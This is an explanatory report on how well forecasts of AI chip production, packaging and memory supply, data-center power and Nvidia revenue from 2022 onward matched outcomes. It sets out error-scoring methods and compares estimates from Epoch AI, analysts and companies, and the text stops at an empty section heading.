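# How accurate past forecasts of AI chip supply and data-center construction have been

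## What has to be forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. The number of accelerators in service and the electricity available to run them determine how much AI computing the world can do. Since 2022, chip makers, market analysts, electric utilities and AI researchers have published forecasts of how many accelerators factories would make, how fast production of their parts would grow, and how much power data centers would draw. Investors, governments and grid planners act on these forecasts. Many of the target dates have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened, and the results can help us judge current projections for 2030. The comparison is complicated because an accelerator has to pass through several industries before it is used, and because people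 use the word "forecast" for statements that are not forecasts.

### From silicon wafer to working data center

The processor starts as a pattern on a logic wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips that other firms design. It makes roughly 90% of the most advanced wafers, according to analysts' figures in the chip-component *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the small rectangles of silicon that become processors.

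A processor needs fast access to data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides by stacking several memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, share the HBM market. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This layer allows denser connections than conventional packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%.

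Finished accelerators go into servers, and servers go into racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, according to the supply-chain blog post *NVIDIA Blackwell*. The rack needs a building with cooling, networking and power distribution, and the building needs a grid connection or its own power plant. All this equipment uses electricity too, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

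A forecast could count accelerators made, sold, delivered, installed, or switched on, and these counts can differ by a lot. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the company probably meant them for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Making those chips had used up wafers, memory and packaging, but they were not yet doing any computing.

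The scarcest input caps the total, because no input can replace another. For example, a factory can't use spare memory without packaging capacity, and a company can't run its accelerators without a powered building. Nvidia warns in its quarterly filing of May 2026 that trouble with "any one component" can hurt its revenue more broadly, because its products are part of larger data-center projects.

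The scarcest input also changes. Epoch AI found that packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory ran short once TSMC expanded packaging. Advanced logic was less of a problem at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, which left them room to outbid the makers of phone and computer chips. For some buyers, the limit was a shortage of buildings with power ready. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that because of this shortage the company might have chips in inventory "that I can't plug in". *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's most advanced logic and its packaging were both in short supply by September 2026.

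A forecaster can therefore predict packaging capacity correctly, multiply by the number of accelerators that fit on a wafer, and still get accelerator output wrong because memory ran out. The steps also have different lead times. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are in fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. Nvidia reports that lead times for its supplies have at times exceeded 12 months, and it describes the expansion of energy capacity as a multi-year process. An analyst can learn a good deal about next year's chip supply from orders already placed, but much less about how many data centers will have power in five years.

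### Plans, promises and predictions

*Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an OTexts online textbook, distinguishes three things that businesses often confuse. A forecast predicts the future as accurately as the available information allows. A goal is what someone would like to happen. A plan is a set of actions meant to bring the forecast into line with the goal. Published numbers about AI supply include all three, often under the same name.

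Company guidance is what a listed company tells investors to expect, usually for the next quarter. On August 26, 2026, a month into the quarter, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, assuming no data-center computing revenue from China. In November it reported $115.8 billion, well above the top of that range. Managers can see the order book when they set guidance, but investors punish a company that falls short, so managers may set it below what they expect.

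A supplier's capacity plan is about how much a production line should be able to make at a given date. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so its plans reach the public through the trade press. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reported market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month. TSMC could still change that plan, because equipment makers were waiting for it to settle its orders for machines that take at least seven to nine months to deliver.

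Analyst estimates are closer to a textbook forecast. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model*, for example, gives quarterly figures for 2023 to 2027 and separates the number of accelerators that capacity orders would allow from the number that actually ship. The firm sells it to cloud companies, chip makers and investors. Outsiders can rarely check such models because they are paywalled.

A market-size claim is an estimate of the dollar value of everything that all sellers together sell or could sell. Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Micron sells HBM and gains if the market looks large, but Goldman Sachs made a similar estimate of $36 billion for 2025, and Epoch AI anchors its own HBM estimates to Micron's figures.

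Utilities forecast load, the electricity their customers will demand, to decide which power plants and lines to build. The hard part is the interconnection queue, the list of requests to connect to the grid. Many of the projects on the list are never built, and the utility has to guess which ones will be.

Research projections usually estimate how large something will be if certain assumptions hold. For example, the International Energy Agency projects that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to around 950 in 2030, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

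Announced projects are the least like predictions. When a developer announces a data center of a given size by a given year, it is stating an intention that often depends on money and power it does not yet have. In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure "over time, subject to definitive agreements". Nvidia cautioned in its May filing that others' public intentions to buy its products are often non-binding and may not lead to committed volumes.

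Plans and sales claims are still worth scoring, because other people base their forecasts on them. But an analyst who was wrong misjudged the world, while a developer whose data center opened two years late failed to carry out its own plan. Pooling plans and sales claims with analysts' forecasts would be unfair to the analysts, because neither a plan nor a sales claim is a neutral best guess.

### Measuring the error

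The basic score is the error ratio, the delivered amount divided by the forecast amount. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low. The horizon is the time between the date of the forecast and the date it is about. Forecasts with long horizons have more time to go astray, so a fair comparison needs a yearly rate:

annualized error = (delivered ÷ forecast)^(1 ÷ horizon in years)

If an analyst forecasts that companies will deliver 100 units two years from now, and they deliver 150, the error ratio is 1.5. The annualized error is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22.

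The annualized error is the true yearly growth factor divided by the predicted one, provided that the analyst started from the right base. Suppose deliveries stood at 50 when the analyst wrote. The predicted rise to 100 in two years means multiplying by 1.41 each year, and the actual rise to 150 means multiplying by 1.73. Dividing 1.73 by 1.41 gives 1.22 again. If the analyst thought deliveries stood at 40, the score also includes that mistake.

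Ratios suit quantities that multiply every year. If a forecaster underestimates growth by the same factor each year, the error in units keeps growing, so the latest years would dominate a score measured in units. The annualized error stays the same because the underlying mistake does not change.

The most common measure of forecast error in business, the average gap between forecast and outcome as a percentage of the outcome, favors forecasts that are too low. If the quantity being forecast is positive, a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be off by any amount. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, concludes that people who use this measure to choose between forecasting methods systematically pick those that predict too little. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* illustrates the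 effect with stock-price forecasts. Ways of combining them that always gave lower figures than the mean or median generally scored better. This makes the measure a bad starting point for judging forecasts of AI supply, where one of the main questions is whether forecasters aimed too low.

Tofallis recommends the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome. The error ratio here is outcome divided by forecast, which only flips the sign of the logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, delivering twice the forecast and delivering half of it are errors of equal size in opposite directions. For the same reason, error ratios should be averaged with a geometric mean (multiply the n ratios together, then take the nth root). The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, while their ordinary average is 1.25, which would wrongly suggest that outcomes tend to exceed forecasts.

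Forecasts are biased when their errors tend to fall on the same side, whatever the size of those errors. Two forecasts with error ratios of 2 and 0.5 are inaccurate but show no bias, while three with ratios of 1.05, 1.1 and 1.1 are accurate but all slightly too low. *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* therefore derives separate measures of accuracy and bias from the logarithm of the ratio.

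Annualizing works badly over very short horizons. Nvidia's guidance for the quarter that ended in October 2026 has an error ratio of 1.07. Annualized over a horizon of a quarter of a year, that error becomes 1.32, as if the company had misjudged its yearly growth by about a third. The plain ratio is a better measure for horizons shorter than about a year.

### Comparing like with like

A forecast and its outcome have to be in the same unit. Accelerators differ in speed, so researchers often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak operations per second. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, so an analyst who correctly forecast the number of chips could still be badly wrong about computing capacity. Dollars are an even trickier unit because they combine quantity with price. *In 2023-2024 We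 Weren’t Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a retrospective by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, expects the number of semiconductors sold to grow by 25–30% between 2025 and 2028 while their average price rises by nearly 185%, in which case even a perfect forecast of units would miss most of the growth in revenue.

A forecast and the figure used to score it must also cover the same things. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers spent roughly $53 billion on chip components in 2025. *AI Chip Components* excludes networking, host processors, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land from that estimate, so comparing it with a forecast of data-center spending would show a very large error even if the forecast were accurate. Similarly, comparing an accurate forecast of chip power with the power drawn by whole facilities would give an error ratio of about 2.

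Dates cause trouble because capacity is measured at one moment and output over a period. In Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying the midpoint of the later range by 12 gives 840,000 wafers for the year. If capacity rose steadily between the two midpoints, the year's total would be about 645,000, so the first method overstates it by 30%. Quarters also vary in length. Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026 is 12% above the quarter before, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026) notes that it includes an extra week, which makes the increase per week about 4%.

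Only an outcome can show that a forecast was wrong. When an analyst doubles last year's estimate for 2027, expectations have changed, but the new number may turn out to be less accurate than the old one. Bajarin states this rule outright, yet the retrospective shows how hard it is to follow. None of its seven opening comparisons cleanly scores a forecast. Five compare an old forecast with a newer one. The other two use actual results, but one compares a single quarter of Nvidia's revenue with a full-year forecast for a narrower category, and the other compares the newest racks with a forecast for the average rack.

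A model from January 2024 forecast worldwide semiconductor sales of $645 billion for 2024 and $718 billion for 2025. The industry's statistics body reported $630.5 billion and $795.6 billion, using the same unit, boundary and period. Dividing the reported sales by the forecasts gives error ratios of 0.98 and 1.11. Outcomes this solid are rare for accelerators, where the "actual" totals are themselves estimates, so an error ratio of 1.1 may not show that the forecast was wrong.

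Lost forecasts are the hardest problem to correct. Analyst firms replace old versions of their models, subscribers cannot republish them, and the predictions people still quote years later tend to be the spectacular ones. Bajarin's retrospective is valuable because it draws on the archive of Bajarin's firm and on licensed work by others, but this also means its authors chose what to include. The surviving forecasts could make past accuracy look better or worse than it was, and analyzing them more carefully will not show which.

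## How many AI chips were delivered from 2022 to 2025, and how well is that known?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip designers had delivered accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, up from about 0.3 million three years earlier. Nobody publishes an official count. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but rarely units, Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, and AMD usually reports its accelerator sales together with its server processors. Any total is therefore an estimate based on financial reports, analysts' research and occasional remarks by chief executives. Epoch AI's estimates are the most complete public ones, and the group publishes its workings, so readers can see where the estimates might be wrong.

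### Turning revenue into chips

For Nvidia, by far the largest seller, Epoch AI starts from the revenue the company reports for data-center "compute", which leaves out most networking equipment. That revenue was $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, with another $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024. The fiscal 2023 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia did not report networking separately at the time and Epoch AI assumed compute made up 75% of data-center revenue.

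The next step is to divide each quarter's revenue among chip generations. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give many details when they present results. They said, for example, that by January 2023 the H100 was bringing in much more revenue than the older A100. The H100 and the later H200 belong to the Hopper generation. Its successor, Blackwell, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025.

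Epoch AI then divides revenue by price. Large buyers negotiate discounts privately, so it sets a price range from press reports and analysts' estimates. The range for an H100 is $27,000–35,000 in 2023, falling to $22,000–30,000 in 2025. For the B200, the first high-volume Blackwell chip, it is $33,000–42,000. At about $37,000 each, $11 billion of Blackwell revenue comes to roughly 300,000 GPUs. A B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so those GPUs count as around 750,000 H100e.

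The method's weak point is the price estimate, because a price that is 10% too high makes the count about 9% too low. What the price should include is also unclear, since some customers buy bare GPUs and others buy whole servers. In one cost breakdown, a complete H100 server costs 38% more than its eight GPUs. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to account for this rather than modeling it in detail.

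The estimate for Google needs more guesswork. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, reports AI revenue that includes networking products and other customers' chips. Epoch AI subtracts both, leaving about $12 billion for 2025, and divides that by a price based on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin but $2,000 at 50%, so a ten-point error in the margin can change the count by a quarter.

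### Nvidia's own count

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the company's cumulative shipments outside China, which gave outsiders their best check on these estimates. His presentation put Blackwell shipments at six million GPUs, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeated that figure and put Hopper shipments at four million.

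Nvidia's six million Blackwell GPUs were three million accelerators, because each Blackwell accelerator contains two processor dies in one package and Nvidia counted each die as a GPU. Epoch AI points out that small print on the slide explained this. A Hopper accelerator has only one die, so comparing the two GPU counts suggests that Blackwell outsold Hopper by 50%, when it sold 25% fewer accelerators. Nvidia also said it expected to ship 20 million GPUs from Blackwell and Rubin, the next generation, by the end of 2026, which means 10 million accelerators. Scoring a forecast of packages against a count of dies makes the error ratio twice what it should be.

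Manufacturing Dive reported in March 2025 that Nvidia had sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs that year to the four largest US cloud companies alone. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped only about 0.7 million to all its customers by the end of that month. Even if the 3.6 million were dies, at two per accelerator, they would make 1.8 million accelerators, so most of the reported sales were probably orders that Nvidia had yet to fill.

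Epoch AI's model estimates that 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs were delivered through October 2025, while Nvidia's figures are 4 million and 3 million. The model's total is only 2% too low because the two errors nearly cancel. Its estimate of computing power is about 7% too low, because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s. Epoch may have attributed some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

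The match for Hopper is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices to fit Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the group fixed a bug that had made its prices too high. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the group raised its price assumptions, which returned its estimates almost to their earlier values. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is therefore the better guide to the method's accuracy.

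### The installed base and its power

The table shows the installed base, calculated mostly by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for each chip and quarter. The ranges for 2022 to 2024 come from separately adding up the low ends and the high ends of its 90% intervals, as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. This is somewhat pessimistic, but errors can line up this way because the same price assumptions affect many quarters. The last two rows apply the same percentage spread.

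| Date | Installed base, million H100e | Range | Chip power, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 | 0.22–0.36 | 0.35 |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 1.3–1.9 | 1.4 |
| End of 2024 | 6.7 | 5.5–8.3 | 5.3 |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | 16–25 | about 12 |
| Mid-2026 | about 32 | 26–39 | no matching figure |

For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100 equivalents (H100e) from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google and smaller amounts from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Adding these to the earlier quarters gives 20.5 million H100e, in line with Epoch AI's rounded total. The mid-2026 figure is rougher. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the installed base in mid-2025 was about 12 million H100e.

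Some sources still cite a lower number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to January 8, 2026. Most of the underlying data ended in the autumn of 2025. That total is about a quarter too low for scoring forecasts for the end of 2025.

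The power column shows the rated draw of the chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that running all the accelerators sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts of facility power, close to the peak demand of New York State. That estimate assumes a facility needs 2.5 times its chips' rated power, a ratio based on a data center full of Blackwell racks. Epoch's other rule of thumb is a factor of two, which would give about 24 gigawatts.

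The early figures are too low because Epoch AI's data leave out chips sold before 2022, cover Google only from late 2022, and include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI's own table shows that the last three supplied about a quarter of the computing power added in the first three months of 2024. This contradicts the group's argument that the gaps hardly matter because those companies made up less than 10% of production at the time. Adding all three to the data at once also exaggerates growth. The table shows the installed base growing 4.3-fold during 2024, but the increase for Nvidia and Google alone was about 3.6-fold. The difference affects how accurate a forecast made in 2023 appears.

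### From sixfold growth to 2.5-fold

The computing power that chip designers delivered per quarter grew about 5.9-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, as Nvidia increased H100 production after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that this quarterly total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a single trend to all the data since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes the 2023 surge, so it overstates the later pace. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply deliveries by about 390, compared with about 98 for 2.5-fold growth.

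Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs are evidence against a slowdown. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e, about as much as the whole industry delivered in the last quarter of 2024.

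The installed base of AI chips tripled in 2025, while deliveries during the year were 2.7 times those of 2024, according to Epoch AI. A forecast of threefold growth would have been right for the installed base but too high for deliveries.

### Why other counts disagree

TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-center GPUs shipped in 2023, while Epoch AI's table lists 1.29 million. Dividing Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2024 by the higher number gives an average of about $10,000 per GPU, although H100s selling for around $30,000 brought in most of the money. Most of the extra 2.5 million must therefore have been much cheaper cards, which add little to the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI deliberately leaves these out, even the L40, a lower-grade data-center GPU that one analyst expected to bring in $2–3 billion that year. Both counts could be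 right, but a forecast's error ratio would differ almost threefold depending on which one was used.

Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s in the third quarter of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for July to September is about 400,000, including the versions for China. Omdia may have used Nvidia's fiscal third quarter, which ran from August to October. Sales were rising quickly, so the later dates could explain part of the gap. Different price assumptions could explain the rest.

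Estimates for the smaller designers vary more. For Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 units, Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis showed more of its reasoning.

The group's mistake about Amazon is more instructive because Amazon later disclosed the actual number. In January 2026 the group estimated that 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators had been delivered over two years, and said it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. It based this mainly on satellite images of two large campuses and guesses about their share of Amazon's fleet. In February Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed". The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, which is a lot for Amazon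 but less than 4% of the world total.

A revision can also change the estimate of computing power much more than the estimate of the number of chips. When Epoch AI learned in January 2026 that Google switches to new TPU generations faster than Epoch had assumed, it raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%.

Public records cover too few sites to establish the total by counting installed accelerators. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a database of individual systems, which captured only 10–20% of the capacity that chip sales imply. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs in the clusters it tracks, about 12% of the four million Nvidia says it shipped. These counts can confirm a minimum, but they can't show whether the true total is 16 million H100e or 25 million.

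Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. A New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* gives Chinese companies about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, which would be nearer 6%. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because they have different dates and the first counts chips located in China while the second counts chips held by Chinese companies. But they differ enough that national totals look less certain than the world total.

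### Delivered chips and working chips

Epoch AI tries to count accelerators that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months between Nvidia's sales and deployment. Because the installed base is growing fast, even a short lag greatly reduces the number of chips that could be running. About 20 million H100e had been delivered by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, only the 16 million delivered by the end of September could have been running by then. If it takes six months, the figure falls to about 12 million.

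A forecast that correctly predicted how much computing power would be running at the end of 2025 would look too low if scored against deliveries. Its error ratio would be about 1.25 if chips started running three months after delivery, and about 1.7 if they took six months. No public source measures this lag well enough to correct for it precisely.

Retired chips matter much less. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, but the chips in its data from 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100e. Even if all of those had been retired, the total for the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower.

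### How large an error these data can detect

The range for the installed base at the end of 2025 is 16 to 25 million H100e, so an error ratio between about 0.8 and 1.25 is not good evidence that a forecast was wrong. For a smaller designer, the ratio should be nearer 2 before it is good evidence, because Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Nvidia reports its revenue, so a forecast in dollars can be scored to within a few percent.

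Long-range forecasts are easier to test. If the number of chips delivered is uncertain by 25%, the annualized error of a one-year forecast is also uncertain by 25%, but that of a three-year forecast is uncertain by only about 8% a year. If an analyst underestimated growth by 20% a year, the forecast would be off by a factor of 1.2 after one year, which is within the 25% uncertainty, and by a factor of about 1.7 after three years, which is well outside it.

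## Were forecasts of GPU shipments and accelerator sales too low?

Most 2022 and 2023 forecasts of accelerator revenue were too low, some by a factor of two within three years. Forecasts of the number of chips were more accurate. Analysts' forecasts for some new products were too high, and in early 2025 they cut a forecast for Nvidia GB200 racks by more than half.

### Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter

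Nvidia's forecasts are the easiest to score because the company publishes both its guidance and its results. It issues guidance for each quarter about a month into that quarter. Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's releases, but some of the guidance comes from reports by Jon Peddie Research and Fortune (2026). The results for the quarters that ended in January and July 2025 are calculated from Nvidia's annual totals and growth rates. The table omits the quarters that ended in October 2024, April 2025, October 2025 and January 2026.

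| Fiscal quarter | Ended | Guidance, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | April 2023 | 6.50 | 7.19 | 1.11 |
| Q2 2024 | July 2023 | 11.00 | 13.51 | 1.23 |
| Q3 2024 | October 2023 | 16.00 | 18.12 | 1.13 |
| Q4 2024 | January 2024 | 20.00 | 22.10 | 1.11 |
| Q1 2025 | April 2024 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 1.09 |
| Q2 2025 | July 2024 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 1.07 |
| Q4 2025 | January 2025 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 1.05 |
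| Q2 2026 | July 2025 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 1.04 |
| Q1 2027 | April 2026 | 78.0 | 81.6 | 1.05 |
| Q2 2027 | July 2026 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 1.06 |
| Q3 2027 | October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | 1.07 |

All 11 results beat the guidance by more than the 2% margin that Nvidia usually attaches to it. The geometric mean of the error ratios is 1.14 for fiscal 2024 and 1.06 for the later quarters. The largest error followed the forecast of the fastest growth. In May 2023 Nvidia (2023) told investors to expect revenue of $11.00 billion, 53% more than in the quarter just ended, and actual revenue was $2.5 billion above that forecast.

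The errors of fiscal 2024 probably reflect surprise at how fast supply grew. The smaller, steadier errors since then look more like a habit of forecasting low. Nvidia has good reasons to do so, because investors punish a miss and the company can't sell what its suppliers fail to deliver. Its November 2023 release lists global economic conditions as the first risk, followed by its reliance on other companies "to manufacture, assemble, package and test our products" (Nvidia, 2023).

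Nvidia also leaves sales that depend on government decisions out of its guidance, such as data-center compute sales to China in 2026. In May 2025 it set its guidance at $45.0 billion after subtracting about $8.0 billion in sales of the H20, an accelerator designed for China, that it expected to lose because of new US export controls. An analyst who had not foreseen the controls but otherwise agreed with Nvidia would have forecast $53 billion, an error ratio of 0.88.

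Financial analysts learned to expect Nvidia's revenue to exceed its guidance. In August 2023, Wall Street expected revenue of $12.5 billion for the quarter ending in October, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia reported $18.12 billion, an error ratio of 1.45. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026) puts the consensus at $66.2 billion and the result at $68.1 billion, a ratio of 1.03.

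### Forecasts for the coming year

TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* (2023) predicted in May that AI server shipments would rise 38.4% that year, to nearly 1.2 million, and that AI chip shipments would rise 46%. Nvidia's data-center compute revenue grew much faster, rising about 3.4-fold between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. The two growth rates aren't directly comparable, because TrendForce was counting chips, while revenue also depends on prices, and TrendForce put the price of an H100 at 2–2.5 times that of an A100.

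If Nvidia had sold only A100s in the first year and only H100s in the second, the higher price would account for a 2- to 2.5-fold increase in revenue, and the number of chips would have grown 1.4- to 1.7-fold. The switch was not that complete, so the number of chips probably grew somewhat more. TrendForce's forecast of chip shipments was therefore about right or moderately too low, at least for Nvidia, which TrendForce thought held 60–70% of the market. An investor who took the 46% as a forecast of Nvidia's revenue growth would have underestimated revenue by a factor of 2.4.

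In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia planned to ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024, up from a target of 500,000 for 2023, according to Business Insider. Near the end of 2024, Omdia estimated how many Hopper accelerators the largest buyers had bought that year. Data Center Dynamics lists the estimates, which total about 1.73 million: 485,000 for Microsoft, about 230,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent, 224,000 for Meta, about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla combined, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google.

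The total for the seven entries alone falls within the planned range, but it includes chips other than H100s. Export controls barred Nvidia from selling the H100 to China, so ByteDance and Tencent probably bought mostly H20s. Without those two, the total is 1.27 million. But the list leaves out every smaller customer. Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2025, less the $11 billion from Blackwell, was about $91 billion. At $35,000 each, the top of Epoch AI's price range for an H100, that would pay for 2.6 million accelerators. Some of the revenue came from other products, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that Nvidia met its plan and probably exceeded it.

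The plan's starting point, a target of 500,000 H100s for the year, is harder to believe. Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped over 300,000 in the second quarter of 2023, a pace of about 1.2 million a year, as Tom's Hardware reported. If that was right, Nvidia would have passed its target by the end of the summer. Either the two figures covered different things or one of them was badly wrong. Tripling Omdia's annual pace would have given a forecast of about 3.6 million H100s for 2024, far above the Financial Times range.

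Omdia's revenue forecast was more accurate. Its February 2024 market report predicted that Nvidia would earn $87 billion from data-center GPUs that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the 'kingmaker,' says analyst firm Omdia*. Nvidia's compute revenue in the nearest fiscal year was $102.3 billion, an error ratio of 1.18. Most of that error was already in Omdia's figure for 2023, which was $34 billion when Nvidia's compute revenue was $38.9 billion. Omdia predicted 2.56-fold growth and revenue grew 2.63-fold, an error of only 3%. The 2023 gap may come from Omdia's narrower definition, since Nvidia's compute category also includes some processors and server parts that aren't GPUs.

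### Market forecasts for several years ahead

The multi-year forecasts were much less accurate. Most were for 2027, which has not arrived, but a forecast of steady growth implies a figure for each year before then. Nvidia's data-center compute revenue gives a low estimate of the whole industry's sales. It was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025, it was about $161 billion, assuming networking made up a fifth of the last quarter's $62.3 billion in data-center revenue.

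A June 2023 model in Bajarin's archive forecast AI computing chip sales of $43 billion in 2023 and $125 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure was reasonable, but the model's growth rate of 31% a year implied sales of $73 billion in 2025, and Nvidia alone sold more than twice that. Nvidia's 2025 sales also exceeded the forecast for the whole market in 2027, and the market would have to shrink by well over half for that forecast to come true.

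An even earlier forecast in the same archive, from March 2023, put extra sales at $10–15 billion, based on the GPUs companies would need to build 40–60 large models over the next one to two years. Nvidia's compute revenue rose by $28 billion in the first year and another $63 billion in the second. Bajarin says such forecasts were too low because they covered the chips needed to train AI but missed the market for running it.

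The research firm Gartner (2023) forecast in August 2023 that AI chip revenue would rise from $44.2 billion in 2022 to $53.4 billion in 2023, counting chips for phones and other devices as well as data centers. Gartner thus expected the whole market to grow by about $9 billion, but Nvidia's compute revenue alone grew by about $28 billion. Its forecast of $67.1 billion for 2024 was at least a third too low. It expected only $119.4 billion for 2027, according to a copy of the release with the full table.

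AMD, like Micron, benefits if its market looks large, so one might expect its estimates to be high. In December 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that a year earlier the company had estimated the data-center accelerator market at $30 billion in 2023 and $150 billion in 2027. Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* gives the new figures as $45 billion for 2023 and $400 billion for 2027. The Next Platform called the $400 billion figure "impossibly large", since other analysts' forecasts for the entire server business did little to explain it.

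The old estimate implied $67 billion for 2025, less than half of Nvidia's sales. The new estimate implied $134 billion for 2025 and $232 billion for 2026. Nvidia's data-center revenue, including networking, reached $272 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, so the "impossibly large" forecast may also be too low.

Zuhair's *AMD's CEO Lisa Su Believes AI Data Center Accelerator Market Will Scale* reports that AMD's next forecast was $500 billion for 2028. Su also said that growth would hold at about 60% a year, which implies $312 billion for 2027, less than the $400 billion AMD had forecast before. The new forecast was therefore less optimistic about 2027, although it is usually read as another increase. The latest estimate is clearly more optimistic. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* reports that in September 2026 AMD told investors to expect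 a $2 trillion market for AI chips by 2030. AMD also set a target in the low $40 billions for its own AI GPU sales in 2027, which outsiders will find much easier to check.

### Prices, product boundaries and units

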